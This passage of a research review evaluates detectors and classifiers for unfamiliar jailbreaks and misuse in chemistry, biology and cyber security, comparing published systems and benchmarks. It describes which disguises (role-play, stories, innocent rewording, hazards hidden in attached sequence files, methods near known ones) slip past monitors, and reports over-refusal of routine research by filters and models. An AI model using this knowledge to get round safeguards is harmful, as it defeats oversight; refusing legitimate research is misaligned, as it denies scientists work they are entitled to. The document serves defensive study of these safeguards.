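Yang and colleagues also drew the update prompts only from the 992 jailbreaks that the detector had correctly flagged, so none of its 33 false alarms entered the training. In use, AdaptiveGuard would start an update whenever it flagged a prompt. With 1 attack in 10,000 requests and a false-alarm rate of 3.5 per cent, a million requests would produce about 35,000 flagged legitimate requests and at most 100 flagged attacks. If the system labelled all of them unsafe, more than 99 per cent of its updates would train it to block legitimate requests. Someone would have to label the flagged prompts first, and the experiment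 did not include that work or its cost.

### The same detector on six new threats

Ming and colleagues tested AdaptiveGuard against SESG, their own system for updating a safety classifier. Some of them work for Sangfor, which sells the classifier that SESG updates, so they had an interest in the result. Their test is still useful because it used threats that got past a classifier in live traffic between April and June 2026.

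Three of the six threats were new in form: requests in classical Chinese, role-play, and requests written as systems of equations. The other three were new in content: false claims about which country a territory belongs to, dangerous safety advice, and help with gambling. For most of the threats, language models wrote about 4,000 training examples in Chinese and English, half harmful and half benign.

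AdaptiveGuard's detector marked between 20 and 60 per cent of the examples as unfamiliar for four of the threats, but none of the examples of territorial claims or dangerous advice. One territorial example is a question about whether hot-pot restaurants in Chongqing should have switched to Korean chilli paste. Apart from the false premise that Chongqing is a South Korean city, this is an ordinary question about food, and a representation trained to separate safe from unsafe prompts is unlikely to encode where Chongqing is.

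The 20 to 60 per cent figure is the share of each batch that the detector marked. It is not a detection rate, because half of each batch was benign. A detector that marked 50 per cent of a batch might have marked all the harmful examples, all the benign ones or a mixture, and Ming and colleagues do not report which. The results also do not divide neatly between form and content, because the detector responded to gambling, which was new in content.

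For the four threats to which AdaptiveGuard's detector responded at all, the team updated AdaptiveGuard on the whole batch, including the examples the detector had not marked. Its F1 on these threats ranged from 86 to 94 per cent, compared with 96 to 98 per cent for the final version of SESG's classifier. The team did not update AdaptiveGuard for the other two threats, and it scored 19 per cent on the territorial claims and 70 per cent on the dangerous advice, while SESG's classifier scored 99 per cent on both. Most of the difference between the systems therefore comes from whether they received training examples of the new harm. AdaptiveGuard's scores on the first four threats are also probably higher than they would have been if it had trained only on the examples its detector marked.

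### Why a rare attack may never form a cluster

SESG uses a separate method to look for harms that are new in content. It represents each conversation with BGE-M3, a language model trained to place texts with similar meanings close together. Using a separate model avoids relying on the features the safety classifier learned. SESG then applies the neighbour score and keeps conversations that score above the 99th-percentile threshold.

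SESG keeps conversations that score above the threshold, groups them by similarity, and sends a group to Sangfor's security team only if it contains at least 30 conversations. If the team confirms a new harm, language models write training data using those conversations as examples. SESG also recomputes the threshold after each retraining, so that a harm the classifier has learned no longer counts as novel.

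The clusters save a lot of work. If SESG processed a million legitimate conversations and kept 1 per cent of them, reviewing those 10,000 one at a time would take weeks. But they could form at most 333 groups of 30, and probably far fewer, because many would not resemble any others.

However, requiring at least 30 conversations in a group also discards rare attacks. If 1 conversation in 100,000 were a new kind of attack, a million conversations would contain ten, too few to reach the minimum even if the neighbour score caught them all and they formed one group. At 1 in 10,000, there would be 100 attacks, but if the score caught half and differences in wording split them into two groups of 25, neither group would reach the security team. Gambling requests come from many customers and can easily reach the minimum, but a person planning a biological attack might send only a handful.

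The minimum also means that SESG cannot stop the first attacks of a new kind. By the time a group is large enough for review, the classifier has already handled at least 30 such conversations and may have allowed all of them. Of the three options described earlier (refusing, escalating and logging), SESG's detector uses only logging.

Ming and colleagues give no catch rate or false-alarm rate for the neighbour score. They report that, in practice, new harms come to light mainly through customers, such as a bank that noticed requests for help with gambling. SESG relies entirely on people to find new jailbreak techniques, because the team considers automatic detection of them unreliable. Sangfor's staff collect techniques from customers, internal tests, research papers and security forums, and supply at least 30 examples of each. SESG's record is therefore little evidence of how well its novelty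 detector works.

### What retraining achieved, and what detection did

Sangfor's classifier made opposite errors on two of the six threats. It missed more than half of the gambling requests. On role-play, it caught nearly all of the harmful requests but also flagged two thirds of the benign ones.

| Classifier | Gambling requests caught | Benign requests flagged, gambling test | Harmful role-play caught | Benign role-play flagged |
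|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting version | 42.58% | 17.79% | 97.38% | 66.87% |
| Retrained on all new examples | 96.92% | 2.01% | 97.62% | 1.40% |
| Retrained on selected examples | 98.88% | 1.50% | 97.70% | 1.71% |

An unknown label could have helped catch the missed gambling requests if they lay far from the training data. It would not have corrected the errors on role-play, because the classifier was already flagging those requests. At best, a developer could let "unknown" override "misuse" for unfamiliar formats, so that the system escalated benign role-play instead of blocking it.

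Retraining reduced both kinds of error, mostly because of the choice of benign examples. For gambling, these were all requests close to the boundary with harmful ones, such as a question about how banks can detect illegal flows of money. For role-play, they were mostly ordinary requests written in the same format as the attacks. These examples prevented the classifier from reducing its training error by blocking a whole subject or format, as AdaptiveGuard could when it trained only on attacks. SESG also selects examples that the current classifier gets wrong or classifies with low confidence, plus some easier ones. This selection made little difference to accuracy compared with using every example, and mainly saved training time.

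The test probably exaggerates the improvement, because Ming and colleagues built it partly from requests that the starting version had misclassified, and almost any new classifier would do better on those. They also tested three jailbreak techniques from published research, which avoids some of this problem. These sets contained only attacks, so the detection rate can be calculated from F1. It rose from about 60 to 89 per cent for classical Chinese, from 70 to 94 per cent for role-play and from 56 to 86 per cent for logical notation. The retraining therefore also helped with attacks from outside Sangfor's traffic, but these sets can't be used to measure false alarms.

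None of these gains measures detection, because in every case people had confirmed the threat and supplied examples before retraining began. SESG's speed doesn't measure it either. An update takes 16 to 24 hours, compared with 40 to 90 hours when staff did it by hand, but these figures exclude the time before somebody notices the threat. If a harm goes unnoticed for three months, saving two days on the update makes little difference. To measure the detector's contribution, Sangfor would have to report how many threats the detector found before any customer did, how much earlier it found them, and how many harmless clusters staff reviewed.

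Over two months of retraining, SESG produced working updates for every threat but one of 15, an attack in a language with little training data. The language models that write SESG's examples are weak in such languages, and Sangfor's staff took over after two failed attempts. The updates did not noticeably worsen the classifier's overall performance. From the starting version to the sixth update, its F1 rose on five of six public benchmarks and fell by 0.24 points on the other.

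### Testing a stream of attacks instead of one request

A run of unusual requests is stronger evidence of a new attack than a single one. Qian and colleagues use this to test whether a stream of attack prompts comes from a source the developer has not seen, where a source is one attack method applied to one model. The developer has examples from several known sources, and the test should raise an alarm only if the recent prompts match none of them.

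The test uses the attacked model's internal representation of each prompt and measures its Mahalanobis distance to each known source. It then compares this distance with those of n_k prompts held back from source *k*:

p_k(x) = (1 + number of held-back prompts at least as far away as x) / (n_k + 1)

If the new prompt comes from source *k*, the probability that p_k(x) is at most *u* is no more than *u*, for any *u* between 0 and 1. This holds for any data distribution, provided that the new prompt and the held-back ones are drawn independently from the same source.

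For each source *k*, a version called Persist-3 averages −log p_k over the last ten prompts. It raises an alarm if the smallest of these averages stays above a threshold τ for three prompts in a row. A prompt that comes from source *k* has a −log p_k of about 1. In the main experiment τ was 2.556, which corresponds to a typical p_k of about 0.08 for the best-matching source.

Qian and colleagues prove a limit on false alarms when all the relevant prompts come from one known source. With these settings, the probability of an alarm at any given prompt is at most

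exp[ −21.95 (τ − μ)² / b² ]

where μ is the average contribution of a prompt from that source and b = log(n_k + 1). With μ = 1 and, say, 100 held-back prompts, the limit is about 8 per cent for each prompt. Added up over a stream of 1,000 prompts, it exceeds 100 per cent and guarantees nothing. The proof also takes the threshold as given, so choosing τ on validation data does not guarantee any particular false-alarm rate.

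The measured rates were much lower. The team used eleven attack methods and four models, leaving out one method at a time. Each stream had 1,000 prompts, and if the source changed, it changed halfway through.

| Test | Streams with an unseen source detected | Alarms on streams from one known source | Alarms on a switch between known sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persist-3 | 45.8% | 0 of 1,835 | 0.6% |
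| SR-DKW, which uses the whole history | 64.8% | 0 of 1,835 | 0.3% |

Persist-3 missed the new source in more than half of the streams, even with 500 prompts from it. SR-DKW did better because it can accumulate weak evidence over the whole stream. The zero false-alarm counts are not fully reliable either. In a separate experiment with shorter streams, Persist-3 raised no false alarms on streams from one known source. When the team divided the same prompts differently, Persist-3 raised 10 false alarms in 2,425 such streams, and its detection rate fell from 46.6 to 41.4 per cent.

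How often the test detected a new method depended almost entirely on how far that method was from the nearest known one. Across the eleven methods, the correlation between this distance and the detection rate was 0.98. This fits the theory, in which detection relies on a gap between familiar and unfamiliar data. It also means that an attacker can evade the test by using a method close to a known one.

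Qian and colleagues also added the tests to two existing jailbreak detectors, using stored attacks on an older Llama model. Once a test raised an alarm, the system escalated every later prompt in the stream. The share of otherwise successful attacks that the system stopped rose by 7.0 to 10.0 percentage points, to between 37 and 50 per cent. It stopped five to eight such attacks for every 100 extra prompts it escalated. These figures assume that escalation always prevents the harmful answer.

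The yield is low given that every prompt in the streams was an attack. Most of the escalated prompts would have failed anyway, because the model refused them or the existing detector caught them. In ordinary traffic, which contains few attacks, the yield would be far lower.

The false-alarm figures count only alarms on known attacks, so they do not apply to ordinary traffic. Like a new kind of attack, a stream of recipes and programming questions comes from none of the known attack sources, so the test could well raise an alarm on it. A developer might treat ordinary requests as one more known source, but they vary much more than prompts from a single attack method. The developer could instead test only requests that a misuse classifier has already flagged. That might reveal a new kind of attack among them, but it would not find attacks that the classifier misses.

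### A detector for images and text

The detectors described so far flag any input that differs greatly from the training data. *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (Liang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presents a narrower detector that looks only for unusual signs of danger. It is designed for models that take images as well as text, and its training data included no jailbreaks.

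The detector uses the model's internal signals. At each layer, a simple classifier estimates the probability that the model is representing the input as unsafe. Liang and colleagues trained these classifiers on 100 pairs of plainly safe and plainly unsafe inputs, and kept the layers where accuracy was at least 90 per cent. This gives a short list of probabilities for each input. They then trained a second network, an autoencoder, to compress and rebuild these lists, using only 320 safe inputs. The novelty score is the size of the error in the rebuilt list, which should be small for safe inputs and larger for others because the autoencoder was trained only on safe ones.

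This method should reduce false alarms on requests that are unusual but harmless. For example, a question about an obscure programming language may have a list of danger estimates like that of any other safe request. The method can also catch a disguised request that the model's final layers misjudge as safe, because attacked inputs in the experiments still produced raised estimates in earlier layers.

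Liang and colleagues tested the detector on three models and five kinds of attack. They set its threshold to flag 1 per cent of 400 safe inputs from SEED-Bench, a set of questions about images. At that threshold, the detector caught at least 99.8 per cent of each kind of attack. The best earlier method caught between 50 and 85 per cent on average, depending on the model.

Results were weaker with 400 safe inputs from MM-Vet2, a harder set that combines several skills. For the worst combination of model and attack, a randomly chosen attack had a larger error than a randomly chosen safe input only 89 per cent of the time. The team reports no false-alarm rate for MM-Vet2, but readers can estimate a minimum from its error statistics. For practical use, the team set each model's threshold at the 90th percentile of the errors on about 200 safe inputs from a third collection.

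| Model | Threshold | Average error, SEED-Bench | Average error, MM-Vet2 | Safe inputs flagged, SEED-Bench | Safe inputs flagged, MM-Vet2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 0.075 | 0.010 | 0.107 | about 2.4% | at least 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.071 | 0.008 | 0.106 | about 3.0% | at least 7.0% |
| CogVLM | 0.041 | 0.002 | 0.080 | about 1.0% | at least 7.7% |

The SEED-Bench rates can be calculated from the reported F1 scores because every attack scored above the threshold. For MM-Vet2, the average error of the safe inputs is above the threshold on all three models, which sets a minimum rate for each. On LLaVA, the largest error was 0.747 and the average was 0.107. At least 4.8 per cent of inputs must have been flagged to produce that average, even if every flagged input had the largest error and every other input was exactly at the threshold. Most errors were smaller than the largest one,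 so the true rates are probably much higher than these minimums.

Safe inputs from two public benchmarks produced very different false-alarm rates at the same threshold. A developer could raise the threshold to reduce false alarms on MM-Vet2, but the detector would then miss more attacks.

The test also left out manipulated benign inputs. The attacks used hidden text, altered images and other manipulations, while the safe inputs were ordinary questions about ordinary pictures. The detector might respond to danger, as Liang and colleagues intend, or partly to the manipulation. Testing benign inputs with the same manipulations, as Waibl and colleagues did with jailbreak formats, would help show which. Liang and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not test attacks designed to alter the internal signals their detector relies on.

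## Tests on biology, chemistry and cyber requests

A brief search found no study comparing misuse classifiers for biology, chemistry or cyber security trained with and without an unknown label, though one may exist. The tests it found use two labels, but they give some idea of how many unfamiliar attacks a third label could catch and which legitimate requests it would flag.

*BioSafe-Guard*, a classifier for requests to design toxic proteins, was trained on only 600 prompts, half of them benign. Its developers built the prompts from a single template, and they warn in the model card that requests in another language, in a role-play or spread over several turns fall outside the training data. The classifier still gives every such request a probability of being unsafe and passes those below 0.5. A team could run the missing experiment with few resources by adding a distance score or a third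 label, then counting how many reworded toxin requests the classifier catches and how many reworded harmless ones it flags.

The most similar test in cyber security uses network traffic instead of requests. *Neurosymbolic Artificial Intelligence for Robust Network Intrusion Detection* (2025) describes a detector trained without one class of attack, which it then has to recognise as unknown. The test sets contain equal numbers of unknown attacks and familiar samples, so even a good score would be weak evidence about false alarms when attacks are rare.

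### Written rules and held-out jailbreaks in chemistry

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic tested a way to produce training data from written rules, called a constitution. For their chemistry classifiers, the harmful part of the constitution covers obtaining, making and using the most tightly controlled chemicals under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and evading the controls on them. The harmless part covers school and household chemistry, subjects unrelated to chemistry, and crimes that involve no chemical weapons, such as phishing. The classifiers learn to pass requests about those crimes because their only task is to detect chemical weapons.

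A language model without safety training wrote requests and answers for every category. The team then created more examples by translating and paraphrasing these and putting them into known jailbreaks. Adding the examples generated from the rules for harmless content improved robustness by more than 40 per cent, probably because they helped the classifiers learn the boundary between harmful and harmless content more precisely.

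One classifier read the request and another read the answer as the model wrote it. The team chose the pair of thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks while keeping false alarms within three limits. Compared with the model alone, the false-alarm rate could rise by at most 0.5 percentage points on longer WildChat conversations and 5 points on OR-Bench, a test of excessive refusals. On single WildChat requests, the rate itself could not exceed 5 per cent.

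The main test used 5,681 jailbreak attempts built with techniques that the team had left out of the training data. Some were entirely new, and some were designed to defeat classifiers. The model refused 14 per cent of these attempts on its own and over 95 per cent with classifiers. On 5,000 ordinary conversations from Claude.ai, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, a net increase of about 19 refusals.

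This is strong evidence that two labels can work against attacks that are new in form. It is not evidence about new content, because all the attempts sought answers to the same ten questions about chemical weapons, a subject the written rules covered. The team also appears to have chosen the thresholds using data that included the held-out attempts, but this probably made little difference because there were only two thresholds to set.

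Part of the success came from the classifier that reads the model's answer, which did better on the held-out attempts than on familiar ones. Sharma and colleagues explain that an unfamiliar disguise in the request does not necessarily make the answer unfamiliar, and that some jailbreaks also made the model write worse answers, which may have looked more suspicious. A classifier that reads the answer can therefore catch some of the newly worded attacks that an unknown label is meant to catch.

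The rest of the system leaves few attacks for an unknown-attack label to catch. If 1 request in 10,000 were an attack and the system missed 5 per cent of attacks, a label that caught half of the missed attacks and flagged another 0.38 per cent of legitimate requests would raise about 1,500 false alarms for each extra attack caught.

The classifiers also affect people who ask about chemistry more than the low average suggests. The model alone refused 3.6 per cent of 1,000 WildChat conversations about chemistry, and the classifiers blocked a further 3.4 per cent, about nine times the increase on ordinary traffic. On graduate-level exam questions, the classifiers' false-alarm rate was 26 per cent.

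### A rule for text that makes no sense

The request classifier's "harmful" label already includes a crude version of an unknown label, because it counts novelty of form as misuse. The classifier's instructions require it to flag any conversation too obscure to understand, so that Anthropic can investigate. They also require it to flag every attempt to teach the model a cipher or a new language, whatever the content.

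This rule blocks many ways of disguising a harmful request. It also blocks requests for help with a cryptography puzzle or a language invented for a novel, and Sharma and colleagues give no separate false-alarm rate for these. A third label would let the developer send such requests to a second check instead of refusing them.

The team also ran a contest in which people attacked an earlier prototype. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get detailed answers to ten dangerous questions about several kinds of weapon. None of them succeeded on all ten, but the prototype refused about 44 per cent of Claude.ai traffic, which was too much for a commercial product.

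Two common strategies among the most successful attempts were rewording a harmful question in innocent terms and eliciting very long answers, which scored well partly because of their length. None of the successful attempts used the well-known jailbreaks that state a harmful aim openly. An unknown label is best suited to strange requests, but the classifiers already handled those in these tests, and the attacks that partly worked looked ordinary.

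### Biological hazards hidden in attached files

An ordinarily worded biological request can be dangerous because of an attached file. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested how often AI systems refuse such requests and how often they refuse normal research requests. Several of the researchers work for LatchBio, which sells software to biologists and so has a commercial interest in fewer refusals.

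The benchmark has 61 routine tasks adapted from published research and 46 "red-team" tasks, which are fictional requests that conceal a hazard. In one red-team task, the user asks for help producing a protein, and only the attached sequence reveals that it is a toxin. One routine task asks for molecules that bind to a snake toxin, as a researcher working on antivenom might.

The team ran ten models from four companies in 16 combinations of model and harness, the software that lets a model open files and run programs. The combinations refused between 7 and 74 per cent of routine tasks and between 1 and 62 per cent of red-team tasks. Nearly all refused routine tasks more often than red-team tasks. Most refusals came from the companies' filters, not the models. For example, GPT-5.5's filter blocked 40 per cent of routine tasks, and the model refused another 4 per cent.

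Systems that refused many routine tasks also refused many red-team tasks, with a correlation of 0.91. Wintermute and colleagues conclude that the filters mostly respond to surface wording. That is plausible, but the benchmark's design encourages this result, because the team wrote the red-team tasks to avoid obvious warning words, while many of the routine tasks contain them. The test shows that the filters miss well-hidden hazards, but not that they would pass more attacks than research requests in real traffic. For security reasons, the team has published only two of the tasks, so outsiders cannot easily check them.

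The team also asked the models to judge whether each task was acceptable instead of carrying it out. GPT-5.5 and Grok correctly refused between 14.5 and 19.6 per cent of red-team tasks, up from 13 per cent. But in one configuration, GPT-5.5 itself refused 20 per cent of routine tasks. If these rates held, having such a model review unfamiliar biology requests would stop few hidden hazards and turn away many researchers. The team calls the results preliminary because the filters blocked many requests before the models could judge them.

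Models sometimes recognise a hidden aim. One task in *ABC-Bench* (2026), a test of biological skills, uses wording designed to conceal that it asks for help getting past the safety checks on DNA orders. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 refused every sample of it. This is only one task, however, and the older Claude Sonnet 4 refused nothing in the whole benchmark.

Developers compete to advertise low rates of mistaken refusal. *RefusalBench* (2026), which compares 19 models on biological research prompts, points out that no shared evidence supports such claims about scientific work. BioSecBench-Refusal does not fully solve this problem, because its routine tasks are harder cases than most biology questions.

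### Six open classifiers on the same tasks

The companies' filters are closed, so Wintermute and colleagues could not tell which part of a system had blocked a request. In August 2026 LatchBio ran a follow-up test on classifiers that anyone can download. *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation* reports results for six of them on 33 red-team and 40 routine tasks. LatchBio pasted the attached files into the text, ran each task three times and took the majority verdict.

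| Classifier | Red-team tasks flagged | Routine tasks accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 76% | 45% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 24% | 72% |
| Nemotron | 9% | 88% |
| Shieldstral, strictest threshold | 24% | under 50% |
| Shieldstral, threshold with most correct verdicts | 0% | 100% |

The post also gives Nemotron an overall score of roughly 28 per cent, but these figures imply that it classified about 52 per cent of all tasks correctly.

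Llama Guard 4 caught the most red-team tasks, 76 per cent, but it also flagged more than half of the routine ones. A classifier that flagged 55 per cent of all tasks at random would catch about 55 per cent of the red-team tasks, and with so few tasks, chance could explain part of the difference. Llama Guard 4 also categorised tasks poorly. Over the repeated runs, it applied its category for weapons of mass destruction 34 times to routine tasks and only 3 times to red-team ones. It mostly flagged the red-team tasks as abuse of a code interpreter, perhaps because they included scripts or sequence files.

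Mistral's Shieldstral returns a continuous score and lets the user choose the threshold, so it can be used to test whether a lower threshold could replace an unknown label. The average score was 0.072 for routine tasks and 0.005 for red-team tasks, so lowering the threshold flagged legitimate research faster than it caught hazards and could not replace the label. The probability that a random red-team task scored higher than a random routine one was 0.41, which, with 73 tasks, is not clearly different from the 0.5 expected from guessing.

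A classifier with no useful misuse score needs other information, but a distance score on the text would probably not provide it. Long protein or DNA sequences are unusual text whether or not they are dangerous, and the red-team tasks are designed to look like normal requests. The detector would need a representation of what a sequence does in an organism. A specialised sequence-analysis program might provide that, but the classifiers in this test had no such tools.

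Reasoning without those tools helped little. The written reasoning of OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard included the term "dual-use" in most runs, but the model still classified red-team tasks as legitimate in 84 per cent of them. In one case it classified a genetic construct as normal crop improvement without analysing the sequence that showed otherwise.

WildGuard, a smaller classifier, sometimes returned neither of its two labels when given long sequences, and instead repeated meaningless phrases or strings of letters. A developer could escalate such requests as "unknown", which seems safer than allowing them and fairer than refusing them. Using a third verdict this way would take little effort, but it would mostly delay biologists with long sequence files.

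LatchBio's results cover general safety classifiers, most of them not designed for biology, and only the part of a system that reads requests. They do not cover the specialised classifiers that large AI companies run, but they show which researchers a misuse label tends to affect. Five of the six classifiers refused requests involving a toolkit for *Salmonella* genetics, a malaria control project, a study of a meningitis virus and a mouse model of multiple sclerosis. These requests used words similar to those used for known dangers.

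### Mirror life and the limits of formal lists

Classifiers trained on lists of known agents also have a gap for hazards that nobody has listed yet. A recent example is mirror life, hypothetical organisms whose molecules are mirror images of those in natural life. In December 2024, a 299-page technical report warned that mirror bacteria could do catastrophic harm to plants and animals. The report and an accompanying article had 43 authors, all of whom had at first doubted that such bacteria could flourish in the wild.

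Shortly before the report on mirror bacteria came out, Kevin Esvelt, one of its authors, tested whether AI models could have worked out the danger. For *Foundation models may exhibit staged progression in novel CBRN threat disclosure* (2025), he asked twelve biologists who did not know of the report to predict what would happen if somebody released the bacteria. The ten who used Claude Sonnet 3.5 as well as web search averaged about 28 points out of 100, and the two who used only web search averaged about 43. A magazine article from 2010 scored 36. Sonnet scored 80 when Esvelt questioned it, although he tried not to reveal the answer. Haiku 3.5, a smaller model, scored 5 under the same guidance and firmly stated that the bacteria could not survive.

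The study was small, and it tested whether models could explain a hazard, not whether a classifier would flag a request about it. Still, a classifier built on a model like Haiku would have been unlikely to recognise the danger from its own knowledge, and training it on a list from before the report would not have helped.

A novelty detector can flag an unfamiliar subject without identifying why it is dangerous. But people had written about mirror organisms since at least 2010, so a question about them may have been similar to ordinary scientific text. If the detector had flagged the subject, nearly everyone affected would have been a researcher or a curious reader, and a reviewer who didn't know about the report would probably have approved their requests.

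Esvelt suggests a different remedy for threats that experts know about but have not published. Biologists could privately train "spotter" models, each to detect one such threat in transcripts of test conversations. A positive result would warn the developer before the threat became public. At least one expert must already know of the threat, so this approach would not help with threats that nobody has thought of.

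The chemistry rules in *Constitutional Classifiers* also depend on lists, since their harmful categories refer to the treaty's schedules. The request classifier's instructions are broader and cover chemical weapons in general, so it might recognise an unlisted hazard, but the held-out test did not measure this.

### Rating a cyber request without a list of topics

A developer could avoid the need for a complete list by judging the properties of a request instead of its topic. Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, propose this for cyber security. Most of them work at Irregular, a security company, and the UK AI Security Institute paid for part of the work. They rate each request on five dimensions:

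- Offensive action contribution is how much of an attack the model would carry out by complying.
- Offensive risk is how much harm that attack could do.
- Technical complexity is the level of expertise that the answer would contain.
- Defensive benefit is how much the answer could improve somebody's security.
- Expected frequency is how often legitimate users make such requests.

The ratings don't depend on what the user claims to want. In one example, two requests for exactly the same actions had different introductions. Three leading models refused one and complied with the other. Linder and colleagues would give both the same ratings, because an attacker can easily write a better introduction.

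The framework can also distinguish between requests that lists of attack techniques classify identically. Three standard frameworks gave the same classification to two nearly identical requests for help making a program start automatically, one on a Windows computer and the other on a specialised network device. Irregular's experts rated the second request as riskier, more complex and less common among legitimate users. An organisation then uses the ratings to decide whether to allow a request. The framework's strictest example policy allows only requests with low offensive risk and at least moderate defensive benefit, while other example policies use all five dimensions.

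A request outside every listed category would still receive five ratings, so in principle the framework needs no unknown label. However, Linder and colleagues relied on human experts for the ratings and leave automatic rating to future work. A classifier trained on the experts' ratings could be as wrong about an unfamiliar request as one trained on the labels "benign" and "misuse". The experts also sometimes disagreed, for example over the skill one task required. Linder and colleagues report no test of how many attacks a policy built on the framework would miss.

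Expected frequency comes closest to a novelty score. Linder and colleagues treat rarity as only weak evidence of bad intent, because administrators perform some legitimate tasks only once a year. They add that refusing a rare kind of request inconveniences fewer people. That is true of any single kind, but an unknown label would flag thousands of rare kinds, which together could make up a noticeable share of traffic.

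The framework rates one request at a time, so Linder and colleagues recommend additional checks across requests to catch projects that an attacker has split into steps.

### Gemini's internal activity under changed data

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) measured how cyber classifiers behave when requests differ from the training data in specific ways. They trained probes, small classifiers that use a model's internal signals while it processes a request. Because the model computes those signals anyway, a probe adds very little computation. The team says its findings informed the probes now protecting public versions of Gemini.

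The team trained most of the probes on short requests and synthetic conversations of several turns. The tests also included prompts of up to about a million tokens (word fragments), mostly computer code, as well as publicly known jailbreaks and attacks that Gemini had rewritten as stories. To choose thresholds, the team counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times as bad as a missed attack, and a false alarm on a benign security question as less than half as bad.

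The table compares three probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model prompted to judge the same requests. The linear probe averages its score over the whole prompt. The attention probe learns which parts matter most, and the windowed probe takes the highest average score over any short stretch of text.

| Test | Linear probe | Attention probe | Windowed probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
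| Short attacks missed | 13.7% | 10.0% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks in very long prompts missed | 99.1% | 87.9% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks over several turns missed | 63.3% | 35.9% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks missed | 70.5% | 2.4% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories missed | 47.6% | 43.4% | 42.5% | 20.7% |
| Benign security questions flagged | 11.4% | 10.1% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Short ordinary coding requests flagged | 1.1% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |

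The linear and attention probes failed almost completely on very long prompts. A harmful sentence among hundreds of thousands of words of code had little effect on an average over the whole text. The windowed probe solved most of the problem without any long training examples. Training an attention probe on long prompts cut its misses to 1.3 per cent but made training 22 times as expensive. An unknown label would have been a clumsy alternative, because a developer can measure prompt length directly.

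The results for jailbreaks and stories fit the pattern in the contest on Anthropic's prototype. When Kramár and colleagues applied known jailbreaks to their short attacks, the windowed probe missed fewer of the jailbroken versions than of the plain ones, probably because the jailbreaks themselves contained clues. Stories, which embed the attack in natural prose, raised the probe's miss rate to over 42 per cent. The team did not put benign requests into the same jailbreaks or story formats, so the table doesn't show how many novelists or teachers the probes would flag.

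One probe design missed only 3.9 per cent of the stories, but it also flagged 44 per cent of long ordinary prompts and 70 per cent of harmless multi-turn security conversations, so its detection rate was of little practical use.

The team also combined a probe with Gemini, which classified only the requests where the probe had low confidence. Sending about 8 per cent of requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower weighted error than using either classifier alone, although the uncertainty ranges were wide and overlapped.

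Under any such rule, an attack that the probe confidently scores as harmless gets no second check. The second check would also be imperfect, since Flash missed a fifth of the stories.

### Which legitimate users an unknown label would flag

An unknown label would add false alarms for people whose work is unlike the classifier's training data, and these people would differ between the three fields. No one has counted them in a test, so the comparison is based on what legitimate requests in each field look like.

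The label would probably affect fewer people in chemistry than in biology or cyber. Everyday chemistry questions cover a fairly stable set of substances and reactions, which a developer can include in the training data. The main exception is research on new compounds. A drug chemist could trigger the label just by asking about a newly made molecule, because earlier training data can't include it.

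Biologists would trigger the unknown-attack label more often because they paste in long sequences and study newly discovered organisms. The problem could be especially bad during an outbreak of a new disease, when public-health laboratories would suddenly send many requests about a pathogen missing from the training data and delays would do the most harm. A developer could quickly add examples of legitimate outbreak research, but these would also make attacks on the same subject look more familiar to the classifier.

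The largest group would be in cyber security, where the classifier has to screen ordinary programming as well as security work. Programmers routinely send error logs, encoded data and code in new languages, all of which can look like a disguise. Defenders also routinely work with unfamiliar content, because they have to respond to newly published flaws, often within hours.

Linder and colleagues suggest giving verified professionals wider access to cyber capabilities. This could help many security testers and perhaps biologists at known institutions. It would be less help to a hobby programmer who triggers the label with a new language, because they may have no professional status to verify.

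## What classifiers in use show about misses and false alarms

Companies that screen real customers can count how many requests their classifiers escalate or refuse. They seldom know which of the requests that passed were attacks, so their figures are much better evidence about false alarms than about misses.

### One refusal in 2,000

The most detailed public figures come from *Constitutional Classifiers++*. After testing the exchange classifier, Cunningham and colleagues built a system that uses less compute and ran it on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. They call this a shadow deployment, which usually means that a system scores live traffic but its verdicts don't affect users.

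A linear probe, which reads the answering model's internal signals, scores every exchange while the model writes. If the score exceeds a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a larger classifier, a specially trained version of Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then adds 0.55 times the probe's logit to 0.45 times the larger classifier's logit and uses the total to decide whether to refuse.

The probe escalated about 5.5 per cent of traffic to the second stage, and the whole system refused 0.05 per cent, so the second stage cleared about 99 per cent of what it received. Without the second stage, the same probe at the same threshold would have refused about 110 times as many exchanges.

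The system needs about a fortieth of the computing power that the single exchange classifier needs, largely because the probe that screens all traffic needs almost none. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on every layer needs about 377,000 operations per word fragment, while a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic's summary for general readers, reports that the system would add about 1 per cent to the computation needed to run Claude Opus 4. The first version of the classifiers added 23.7 per cent.

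The new rate is 87 per cent lower than the 0.38 per cent published for that first version. The fall is smaller when measured against Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the older design, which refused only 0.073 per cent of production traffic.

| System | Computing cost, older design = 100 | Production traffic refused | Serious holes found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, separate request and answer classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
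| Single exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Probe, then probe and larger classifier combined | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

In this comparison, the final system refused about a third less traffic than the older design and slightly more than the two systems in between. The systems guarded different models at different times, so small differences in refusal rates mean little, but the drop in cost is much clearer.

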